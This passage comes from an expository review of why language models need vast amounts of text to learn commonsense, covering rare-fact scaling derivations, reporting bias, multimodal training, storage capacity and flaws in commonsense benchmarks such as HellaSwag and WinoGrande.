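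The HellaSwag example from the previous section gives a rough idea of what the remaining text could add. Suppose that a developer trained one copy of the 4B model on 32 trillion tokens and another on all 300 trillion. With β at 0.6, the formula predicts a gain of about one point from more than nine times as much text. With β at 0.4, which fits the measured scores about equally well, the gain is between four and five points. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the 500 billion tokens behind the example, and both depend on the remaining text being as useful as the text already used. It is probably less useful, since developers tend to use their best text first.

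## Why would commonsense need so much text?

In the RoBERTa experiments, commonsense scores rose clearly only after the models had learned most of the grammar. At modern scale, each doubling of the text usually adds less than the one before. There are at least four explanations for why everyday knowledge takes so much text to learn, and they lead to different predictions about what more text would do:

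| Explanation | Effect of more text of the same kind | What else should help |
|---|---|---|
| Many everyday facts are rare in text | Scores keep rising, but more and more slowly | Text that covers unusual situations more often |
| People leave out what everyone knows | Some errors stay, however much text there is | Text in which people spell out the obvious |
| Text is a poor substitute for seeing and touching | Physical knowledge improves slowly | Images, video or practice in handling things |
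| Small models run out of room | Scores rise until the model is full | More parameters |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the main limit may differ between small and large models.

### Rare facts

A few things come up constantly in text, but many others hardly ever do. Countless sentences involve someone opening a door, but far fewer involve someone washing a dog with shampoo. A model may need a lot of text simply to see the rarer facts often enough to learn them.

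We can work out how slow this would be. Suppose that we rank facts from the most common to the rarest, and that each training example draws on one fact. The fact of rank r appears with probability

p<sub>r</sub> = c × r<sup>−(1+a)</sup>

where a is a positive number and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. Suppose also that a model learns a fact once it has appeared k times. Then, for D training examples:

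1. The fact of rank r appears about D × p<sub>r</sub> times.
2. The rarest fact that the model learns, which has rank n, appears k times, so D × c × n<sup>−(1+a)</sup> = k.
3. Solving for n gives n = (cD/k)<sup>1/(1+a)</sup>. The number of facts learned therefore grows as D<sup>1/(1+a)</sup>.
4. The model makes an error when a new example draws on a fact beyond rank n. Adding up the probabilities of all those facts gives about (c/a) × n<sup>−a</sup>.
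5. Putting the value of n from step 3 into this expression shows that the remaining error falls as D<sup>−a/(1+a)</sup>.

If a is 0.25, the two exponents are 0.8 and −0.2:

| Amount of data | Facts learned | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 100% |
| 10× | 6.3× | 63% |
| 100× | 40× | 40% |
| 1,000× | 251× | 25% |

The model keeps learning new facts at a good rate, but each is rarer than the last and so prevents fewer errors. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data. The value of k affects how much data the model needs to reach a given error, but not how quickly the error falls after that.

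Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives this exponent for an even simpler learner, one that memorizes every training item and makes errors only on new ones. The slow decline in error depends on the long tail of rare items. With a fixed number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. Hutter calls this a toy model, and it leaves out generalization. A real model trained on text about falling cups and plates may not need text about falling vases.

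Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea from facts to skills. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible units called quanta, such as the ability to retrieve a fact or carry out a step of arithmetic. A model learns a quantum after seeing a threshold number of examples that use it, so the derivation above applies with quanta in place of facts.

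Michaud and colleagues tested this theory on small networks that had to learn 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned individual puzzles quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly. In the Pythia language models, however, predictions of most tokens improved gradually as model size increased. They suggest this is because most predictions draw on many quanta. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then fit both sudden and gradual improvement.

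A smooth learning curve is also weak evidence for any one theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a rival model in which skills are learned one after another, and it also produces a power law, but with a different exponent. Better evidence comes from counting how often a fact appears in the training text and checking whether a model knows it.

### How often does a fact have to appear?

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to individual quiz questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

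People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every matching document from a web corpus, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many matching documents before the deletion, so the original model had learned the answers from those documents.

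They doubted that larger corpora would help much with rare facts, since a roughly fivefold increase in text usually brings only small gains. Changing the source may not help much either, because a new corpus tends to repeat the facts that were already common. When they ranked quiz questions by the number of matching documents in each of five corpora, the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

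More recent work suggests that models learn faster than these counts imply. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in the training text of models with 360 million parameters, so the number of appearances was known exactly. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 appearances and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper attributes the difference partly to overcounting, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that Dante was born there. Kandpal and colleagues' own check supports this, since only a third of the documents they sampled contained enough information to answer the question. The questions about the planted facts were also multiple-choice, which makes them easier than open questions.

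The pattern still holds for recent models. *KoAGE* (2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on new Korean words, and the models did better on words that appeared more often in a sample of text. They also did better on older words than on newer ones with the same number of mentions, perhaps because the sample missed some of the older words' earlier uses.

None of these experiments shows a clear point at which a model learns a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore treats recall as improving with each encounter. This doesn't change the exponents in the derivation, as long as the chance of recall depends only on how many times the fact appears and approaches 100% as that number grows.

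It is less safe to assume that every kind of knowledge needs the same number of appearances. A million words of English contain tens of thousands of sentences, most of which illustrate subject–verb agreement, yet the RoBERTa models trained on a million words did little better than guessing on it. Rarity can help explain why Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues found that commonsense scores rose late, but difficulty must matter too. The counting studies also all concern names, quiz facts or vocabulary. Appearances of a piece of commonsense are much harder to count because people often don't state it.

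### People seldom write what everyone knows

Gordon and Van Durme described how often people write about something can differ greatly from how common it is in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Writers mentioned people's eyes almost 400 times as often as their spleens, although nearly everyone has both. Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, but in 2006 the United States had about 100,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes.

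Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They trace it partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People rarely say "a man with two legs", because the listener already assumes he has two. People also prefer to talk about what is interesting or important, so they are more likely to write about a murder than a breath.

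A larger sample can make up for rarity, but it doesn't correct reporting bias. Suppose that when writers mention a banana's colour, they call it green 60% of the time and yellow 40%. These numbers are invented, but "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. A program that estimates colour by counting might get the right answer from 10 mentions by luck, but from a million it will almost certainly conclude that bananas are usually green. More text of the same kind improves its estimate of what people write without correcting its conclusion about bananas.

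A model that does more than count mentions might avoid this problem, because text also contains indirect clues. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme suggested looking for such sentences. The question is whether language models learn to use them without being explicitly trained to.

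Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that they did so only in part. They compared how often people do various things over a lifetime with the probabilities that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to the corresponding verbs. They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

| Source of the estimate | Mismatch with real frequencies |
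|---|---|
| Word counts from web text | 2.94 |
| RoBERTa | 3.08 |
| BERT | 3.77 |
| GPT-2 | 3.77 |

The models gave better estimates than the word counts for some frequent actions, such as eating and blinking, but they exaggerated rare events even more. BERT greatly overestimated how often people die, possibly because Wikipedia has many biographies of dead people. When Shwartz and Choi asked what happened when a man turned on a faucet, one model wrote that water ran in a steady stream, while the largest GPT-2 model wrote that the man's blood was sprayed everywhere.

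A weakness of the comparison is that a language model is trained to predict text, and a model that gave "breathes" a probability matching how often people breathe would predict text badly. A model could encode the fact that people breathe all the time and still give the word a low probability, because writers usually mention something else.

### Does scale remove the bias?

Colour provides a cleaner test, because we can ask a model directly which colour is typical. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models of that time did worst on objects with a single typical colour, which people have the least reason to mention. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models. The table shows accuracy on 198 single-colour objects, such as carrots and spinach, with 11 colours to choose from and after five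 worked examples.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from Google's books | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-3 | about 350M | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | about 1.3B | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | about 6.7B | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 | about 175B | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8B | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62B | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540B | 80.8% |

The largest models scored nearly twice as high as word counts did, and only one of the ten PaLM errors discussed was a clear mistake. The text therefore contained enough information about typical colours, despite the bias. Models in the same family generally train on the same text, so the larger ones probably did better because of their extra parameters.

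The worked examples helped too. Without them, the largest PaLM model scored only 53.0%. It had apparently learned many colours that it output only when examples showed what kind of answer was wanted.

Colour may be an easy case, since there are few options and many indirect clues. Unlikely events seem harder. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models distinguish impossible events from possible ones better than unlikely events from likely ones. Reporting bias would explain this, because people hardly ever write about impossible events but write about unlikely ones at length.

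*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that learn from captioned images and found errors that scale barely reduced. Someone who posts a picture of a dog and a cat rarely writes which one is on the left, and has no reason to write that there are no parrots. The paper estimates that in one collection of 2 billion captioned images, only about 0.1% of captions describe where things are in relation to each other.

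Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, more parameters and training data did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning and helped only slightly with negation. Counting, which captions mention more often, did improve, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more compute.

Asking people for the missing information worked better. Under ordinary instructions, workers captioning 100 photographs wrote 2 captions that contained a meaningful negation and 2 that described what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. In a small training experiment, examples rich in counting raised a model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same number of ordinary examples raised it only to 50.7%.

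These results apply to language models only by analogy. OpenCLIP learns by picking the right caption for an image from a set of candidates, and it can often do this without knowing left from right. The training method might therefore explain the poor results as much as the captions do. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on the spatial test, though nobody outside the companies knows whether more data or better-chosen data was responsible for those scores.

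Together with the colour results, this suggests that a large enough model can work out what people leave unsaid only if the text contains indirect clues to it. Without those clues, more text of the same kind leaves out the same information.

### Learning about the world without seeing it

Some knowledge may be missing from text because people learn it before they can speak. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include the facts that solid objects keep their shape and that you can't grab something out of reach. A toddler who drops a spoon sees how it falls, hears it hit the floor and can try again with a cup, but a sentence about a dropped spoon leaves out nearly all of this.

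The strong form of the argument is that no amount of text can make up for a lack of experience. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 by imagining an octopus that learns human language underwater but has never seen the things on land that people talk about. The colour results count against the strong form, at least for simple properties, since GPT-3 learned the colour of carrots from text alone. A weaker form is that text is an inefficient source of physical knowledge. If so, a model that also receives images or video should learn more about the physical world from the same amount of text.

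Early experiments gave this some support. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that models trained on images as well as text did better on the colours, shapes and materials of objects, although they still showed reporting bias. But image and video models also train on different text. *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (2021) found that training BERT on the captions of YouTube videos, without the videos, raised its score on PIQA, a benchmark of physical commonsense, by a few points. Some of the apparent benefit of training on images and video therefore came from text about more practical subjects.

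*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by training pairs of models on identical text. The training data was 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text, but for one model in each pair, blank padding replaced every image. The models came in six sizes, the largest with 3 billion active parameters.

The images barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text, with a gap of at most about 0.13%. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also similar. On spatial problems described entirely in words, the largest model with images had a lasting advantage in locating objects, navigating and planning. Its gains in physical commonsense were less consistent.

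Other experiments also found that adding data such as video changed general language ability little. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compared training on 520 billion tokens of text with training on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data, including raw video and video of actions. Performance on text stayed roughly the same. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) reports that later training on video and images left a small model's commonsense and knowledge scores largely unchanged.

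This is evidence against the idea that a lack of images is the main limit on commonsense scores at this scale. It is weaker evidence against the efficiency argument, for two reasons. The models in *More Than Seeing* were trained to predict only the text, so they never had to predict what a scene would look like a moment later. Their 250 billion training tokens may also already have covered most of what the benchmarks cover. Images may matter more when text is scarce, and *Language with Vision* (2022) found that they helped mainly on tasks with little training data. A better test would be to train models with and without video on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion tokens of text, and see whether the gap in physical commonsense shrinks as the amount of text grows.

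### How much can a model store?

Even if the text contains everything a model needs, the model has to store it in a limited number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much models can store in 2024 by training them on biographies of invented people. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained.

Knowledge can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possible dates carries slightly more than 16 bits, because 16 such questions can distinguish 65,536 possibilities. Adding a birth city, university, field of study and employer brings the total to about 47 bits, and the name adds a few more.

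Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the biographies of nearly 4 million people, and one with 7 billion could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

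Other methods give different numbers. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 with a different task. The number of bits per parameter depends on what the model stores and how researchers measure it, but in all of these experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

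A small model may stop gaining from more text because it runs out of capacity. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a model with N parameters can hold N/C quanta if each takes up C parameters. Once it has seen enough text to learn that many, further text can't add any. Combined with the derivation for rare facts, this implies that the amount of text needed to reach the limit grows as N<sup>1+a</sup>. With a at 0.25, a model twice as large can use about 2.4 times as much text. Such a limit would explain the ceiling in Krajewski and colleagues' fitted law.

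Limited storage alone probably doesn't explain why commonsense would need so much text. If an adult's everyday knowledge amounts to 10 million statements of 20 bits each, which is a guess, it takes up 200 million bits. A model with 1.3 billion parameters could hold more than ten times that at 2 bits per parameter, although it also needs that space for names, dates, spellings, phrases and everything else that helps it predict the next token.

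*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows how severe this competition can be. The researchers mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, the 320,000 biographies would have taken up only a small part of the model's capacity. The model began to learn them once their share rose above about 30%, and larger models made the same jump at lower shares.

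Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Training favours whatever most reduces prediction error for the space it takes up, so the model doesn't store a fact that rarely helps prediction while there are more useful patterns to store. The number of times a fact must appear to be learned, which is held fixed in the rare-fact derivation, therefore depends on the size of the model and the rest of its training text.

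Allen-Zhu and Li found the same kind of competition when they mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk text. The models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk when each fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3 times less when each appeared 1,000 times. Marking the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address identifies a page's source, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

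Gu and colleagues also found that a small model can learn more biographies if the developer randomly removes some of them from the training data. The remaining ones then appear often enough for the model to store them. A model with limited capacity can therefore learn more facts from a corpus that contains fewer distinct ones.

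## Do higher scores mean more commonsense?

Most of the experiments on corpus size, model size and text quality measure commonsense by benchmark scores. But a model can also score higher because it is better at spotting answers that look right, or because its pretraining data included the test questions. If more text also makes either of these more likely, benchmark scores overstate how much commonsense the extra text provides.

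### How well can a model do without the question?

One check is to show the model only the answer options, without the question. The resulting score, called the answer-only baseline, should be close to chance if the options contain no clues to the correct answer.

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, measured this baseline for six DeepMind models with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters. The largest was Gopher. All six learned from the same collection of text, so the differences between them come from model size. The researchers scored each answer by its average log probability per token, once after the question and once on its own. The table compares the smallest model with the largest:

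| Benchmark | Without the question | With the question | Gain without | Gain with | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.8% → 57.0% | 28.0% → 79.1% | 31.2 | 51.1 | 19.9 |
| WinoGrande | 48.5% → 50.8% | 51.3% → 71.1% | 2.3 | 19.8 | 17.5 |
| Social IQa | 35.5% → 36.3% | 42.0% → 50.2% | 0.8 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| PIQA | 60.2% → 73.2% | 62.6% → 80.5% | 13.0 | 17.9 | 4.9 |

The HellaSwag score rose by 51.1 points, but it rose by 31.2 points even when the models couldn't see how the scene began. The difference of 19.9 points is close to the remaining gain on WinoGrande, although the full HellaSwag score rose more than twice as much as the full WinoGrande score. On PIQA, less than a third of the gain remains after subtracting the answer-only gain. Between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, the full PIQA score rose by 3.1 points and the answer-only baseline by 3.2, so seeing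 the question helped the larger model no more than the smaller one.

Some wrong answers are odd whatever the question is, such as advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. Rejecting them takes some commonsense, so subtracting the whole answer-only gain probably removes some real knowledge. But a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and a better language model may just recognize clumsy machine-written text. We can't tell from the baseline how much of the answer-only gain comes from each. The remaining gain measures how much better the models became at judging whether an answer fits its question, which is narrower than commonsense.

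Subtraction also puts large models at a disadvantage. A model that gets 57% of HellaSwag right without the question can gain at most 43 points from reading it, while one that gets 26% right could gain 74. We can correct for this by dividing each model's gain from the question by the most it could have gained. From the smallest model to the largest, this share rises from 3% to 51% on HellaSwag, from 5% to 41% on WinoGrande, from 10% to 22% on Social IQa and from 6% to 27% on PIQA. So the larger models used the question better on all four tests, but how much better depends on how we calculate it.

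The same problem affects comparisons of training data. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models on HellaSwag with and without the question. Pythia-1B, trained on 300 billion tokens, scored 46% with the question and 37% without it. SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on trillions of tokens, scored 70% and 52%. SmolLM2's lead is 24 points with the question and 15 without it, so most of the lead doesn't depend on reading the question. The models also differ in size and in the kind of text they learned from, so the comparison is only a rough indication of what more data does.

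On average, the models kept 68% of their answers when the question was removed. Chizhov and colleagues concluded from this and other problems that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure commonsense. The 68% figure makes the test look worse than it is, because a person who guessed the sensible ending without the question would also keep that answer after reading it. The change in accuracy is more informative. Including the question raised accuracy by about 22 points for each of the two largest models (32 billion parameters), the same as for Gopher.

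### How much does the scoring rule matter?

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues also tested one model, with about 7 billion parameters, under different scoring rules and prompt formats. The choice made a large difference on two of the four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best setting | Worst setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.5% | 50.8% | 19.7 |
| PIQA | 78.7% | 62.5% | 16.2 |
| Social IQa | 48.5% | 43.9% | 4.6 |
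| WinoGrande | 62.0% | 59.7% | 2.3 |

The scoring rule mattered most. Besides the average per token, the researchers tried the total log probability and a rule that measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer:

Score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer)

Suppose a scene opens with a woman trying to bathe a dog. The ending "she smiles at the camera" is common in video captions, so a model might give it a log probability of −10 on its own and −9 after the opening (all numbers here are invented). "She gets the dog wet" is rarer, and might get −18 on its own and −11 after the opening. The smile has the higher total after the opening, and also the higher average, because the two endings have the same number of words. The third rule selects the wet dog, because the opening raised its log probability by 7 and that of the smile by only 1.

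The third rule therefore partly serves the same purpose as the answer-only baseline. It can also lower scores, because a model no longer gets credit for preferring answers that are more probable on their own. So a lower score under this rule doesn't necessarily mean the model knows less.

Averaging per token tends to favor longer answers, because later tokens have more text before them and are easier to predict. In Chizhov and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model chose correctly 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest, but only 59% when a wrong one was.

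The 19.7-point range on HellaSwag is more than twice what the 5B-A0.3B model gained when Wu and colleagues quadrupled its training text. A difference between scores from two papers can therefore look like an effect of data when it comes entirely from the scoring. Comparisons within a single experiment avoid this problem if the researchers score every model in the same way.

A test's format can also make its scores understate a model's knowledge. With 64 worked examples in the prompt, Gopher's Social IQa score rose from 50.2% to 57.5%, but its scores on HellaSwag and PIQA barely changed. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues think this is because Social IQa is written in less natural language, so the examples helped the model identify the kind of answer the test required.

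### What happens when the questions are faulty?

In one Social IQa item that all six DeepMind models got wrong, Tracy stayed away from home one evening and resisted Riley's attacks. The question is what Tracy needed to do beforehand. The benchmark's answer is "find somewhere to go", but "make a new plan" seems about as good. A model that picks the second answer loses a point, even though its choice doesn't show a lack of commonsense.

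Chizhov and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions for such problems. Its answer differed from the official one on 3.7% of the questions. It rated two or more options equally good in 21.1% and every option implausible in 4.1%. It also flagged grammatical errors in the openings of almost 40%.

If the first three groups don't overlap, we estimate that a model with perfect commonsense would score around 83%. It would correctly answer the 71.1% of questions that are sound, about half of those with several good answers, and a quarter of those with none.

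However, people score 95.6% on HellaSwag, and Qwen-2.5, one of the 32-billion-parameter models, scored 92% when given all four options. Claude may therefore have been too quick to judge two answers equally good. Something other than plausibility may also reveal the official answer. Even on the questions where Claude found no option plausible, Qwen chose the official answer 83% of the time. It might have picked the least bad option or recognized the only ending written by a person.

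Wrong labels limit how high a score can go, and this can look like saturation. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. A model that knows every right answer scores 90%, and further training can't raise its score. A developer who doubles the corpus and sees no gain might wrongly conclude that the model has stopped learning. This can't be the main reason for the slowing gains in Wu and colleagues' runs, because their models scored well below any such limit.

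Disagreement between people also lowers the practical limit on scores. People score only 84.4% on Social IQa and 88.9% on CommonsenseQA. Studies cited in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) suggest that official answers can conflict with what people prefer, and that these preferences can vary between populations. A model that scores 95% on a test where people score 84% has probably learned the habits of the people who wrote the answers as well as more commonsense.

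### Do repaired tests give different results?

Chizhov and colleagues made a cleaner test, GoldenSwag, by removing HellaSwag questions with language errors, doubtful answers or large differences in answer length. They also removed questions that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without being given the question text. This left 1,525 questions, about 15% of the original set. On GoldenSwag, smaller models scored lower than on HellaSwag and larger ones scored higher.

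The wider gap suggests that larger models have a real advantage on sound questions, but the filtering also contributed to it. Eight of the ten models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so removing the questions that most models could guess mainly removed those that small models could guess. When given only the answers, the small models scored below chance on GoldenSwag. The remaining questions therefore tend to have wrong answers that look better than the right one, unlike a fair sample of sound questions.

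*WinoWhat* rewords WinoGrande's sentences so that the blank comes at the end. Normally, the tester fills the blank with each option and adds up the log probabilities of the words that follow it. With the blank at the end, the tester can score the option itself. The researchers used five language models to generate new wordings, then chose the best and corrected 433 of them. They also removed 82 invalid questions and left out 22 doubtful ones.

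All the models did worse on the reworded questions:

| Model | WinoGrande | *WinoWhat* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 54% | 53% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 60% | 52% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 61% | 52% |
| Pythia-12B | 63% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 62% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |

The four Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Their WinoGrande scores rise by nine points with model size, but that gain disappears when the questions are reworded. The Llama 2 models still improve with size on the reworded questions.

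Llama 2 7B is about the same size as Pythia-6.9B but was trained on 2 trillion tokens. It scores eight points higher on the original WinoGrande questions and six points higher on the reworded ones, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on the original wording. The extra text is a plausible cause, but the two models' training text and training recipes also differed.

The scoring changed along with the wording, so the lower scores don't prove that WinoGrande overstates what models know. Scoring the option itself may favour whichever word is more common in text. The new sentences also aren't always good English. In a sample of 100, three annotators unanimously accepted only 85.

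### Did the models see the questions in training?

Contamination is especially a problem for studies of corpus size. A larger sample of the web is likely to contain more test questions, so a model trained on it may score higher partly because it has seen more of the answers.

The age of the test matters too. The original Winograd schemas have been public since 2012. *WinoWhat* reports that 58% of them appear in RedPajama, an open corpus that imitates the training text of the first Llama models, and around 30% in the Pile. None of the validation questions in WinoGrande, which dates from 2019, appear in full in the Pile, and RedPajama contains only 22 (1.7%), all from academic papers. Researchers who quote benchmark questions can therefore inadvertently add them to the next model's training text.

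The first Llama models didn't do significantly better on those 22 questions than on the rest. This is only weak evidence that contamination didn't help them, because a score on 22 questions has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. But even if a model got all 22 right only because it had seen them, its overall score would rise by less than two points. The Pythia models also did worse on the reworded questions, even though none of the originals were in their training text.

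The older schemas are more of a concern. When the researchers reworded 100 of them, Llama 2 70B's score fell from 88% to 66%. When they reworded 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private, it fell from 79% to 70%. We would expect a larger drop on the older schemas if the model had memorized some of the famous sentences, but with samples this small, chance could explain much of the difference.

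A training corpus can contain correct answers to HellaSwag questions even if it doesn't include a copy of the benchmark. About two thirds of the benchmark's validation questions come from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The right endings come from the articles themselves, so a corpus that includes the website contains them but not the wrong endings. A larger web corpus is more likely to include any given article.

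Developers can search the training data for test questions and delete the documents that contain them, as DeepMind did for documents that overlapped heavily with its tests. These searches usually look for long runs of matching words, such as the 13-word runs GPT-3's developers used, so they can miss questions that have been reworded or translated.

### Do commonsense scores predict anything else?

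If commonsense benchmarks measure a general ability, models that do well on them should also do well on other tasks that need it. Gevers and Daelemans tested this on 23 open models from six families, which have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran the models on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQa and PIQA, and on a revised version of each, including GoldenSwag and WinoWhat. They also used eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. One tests reasoning about false beliefs. In a typical problem, someone puts their keys in a drawer and leaves, someone else moves them, and the model has to work out where the first person will look.

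A strong model may do well on everything, so a simple correlation between two tests isn't enough. The researchers therefore added three control tests: BLiMP for grammar, and parts of MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond for academic knowledge. They then predicted how models would do on each task in the following way:

1. Leave out all the models from one family.
2. Using the other five families, fit a formula that predicts task scores from model size and the control tests.
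3. Fit a second formula that also uses the commonsense scores.
4. Apply both formulas to the family left out, and repeat for each family.

They measured the quality of the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score. For false beliefs, adding commonsense scores raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48. For TRIP, a test of whether physical events make sense, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The other six tasks gave weaker or less consistent results:

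| Task | Questions | Did commonsense scores help predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | about 192 | yes |
| TRIP (physical events) | about 100 | yes |
| Presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted) | about 201 | yes, but less |
| Implicature (what a speaker implies) | about 121 | on one of two measures |
| Indirect requests | about 64 | on one of two measures |
| TimeDial (time in conversations) | 60 | on accuracy, the only usable measure |
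| SARC7 (sarcasm) | about 100 | no |
| CEI (what a speaker feels) | 31 | no |

Several of these sets are very small. On CEI, one question changes the score by more than three points, so even a perfect measure of commonsense might not predict the result. The two largest sets are among the three with the clearest gains, which suggests that noise obscures some of the relationship in the other sets. But noise doesn't explain everything, because on implicature, models with higher commonsense scores tended to do worse by one of the measures.

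In a second analysis, Gevers and Daelemans adjusted the correlations directly for model size, family and the control tests, and none remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, that analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. Together, the results suggest that a higher benchmark score is useful evidence about performance on a few related tasks but weak evidence of commonsense in general.

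The revised benchmarks were no better at predicting the other tasks. Three of the four ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. *WinoWhat* changed the order, but it was much worse at predicting performance on false beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. This might be because many smaller models score close to chance on *WinoWhat*, so their order is largely random. Removing faults from a test therefore doesn't guarantee that it measures commonsense better.

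### How do the best models do in late 2026?

Scores on the old benchmarks have little room left to rise. *WinoWhat* lists 87.5% on WinoGrande for GPT-4, released in 2023, compared with 94% for people. Qwen-2.5's 92% on HellaSwag was already close to the human score, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that even tests designed to stay difficult for years are now saturated within months.

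Some test designers have responded by writing questions whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? The short distance suggests walking, but they should drive because the car has to be there to be washed.

SimpleBench contains 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them tricks of this kind. Each question has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%. On earlier versions of the SimpleBench leaderboard, OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 76.4%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

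Those scores are above the human average of 83.7%, which has a margin of error of about five points because it comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each. So the best models do at least roughly as well as people on these questions, which were chosen because models found them hard.

A model with a high average score can still make occasional mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests for these with 544 simple prompts in groups of four variations. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

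Scattered mistakes would produce roughly this result. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four in a row right about 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. A wrong count may come from misreading the picture rather than from a lack of commonsense.

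### Why can't these scores isolate the effect of pretraining data?

SimpleBench scores more than doubled between o1-preview and Claude Fable 5.1, but we can't tell from this how much additional pretraining text contributed. Developers now also train models after pretraining, using example answers and rewards for good results. This training can teach a model to check whether a question contains a trick. It can also expose the model to benchmark questions, or close imitations of them, that were not in its pretraining text.

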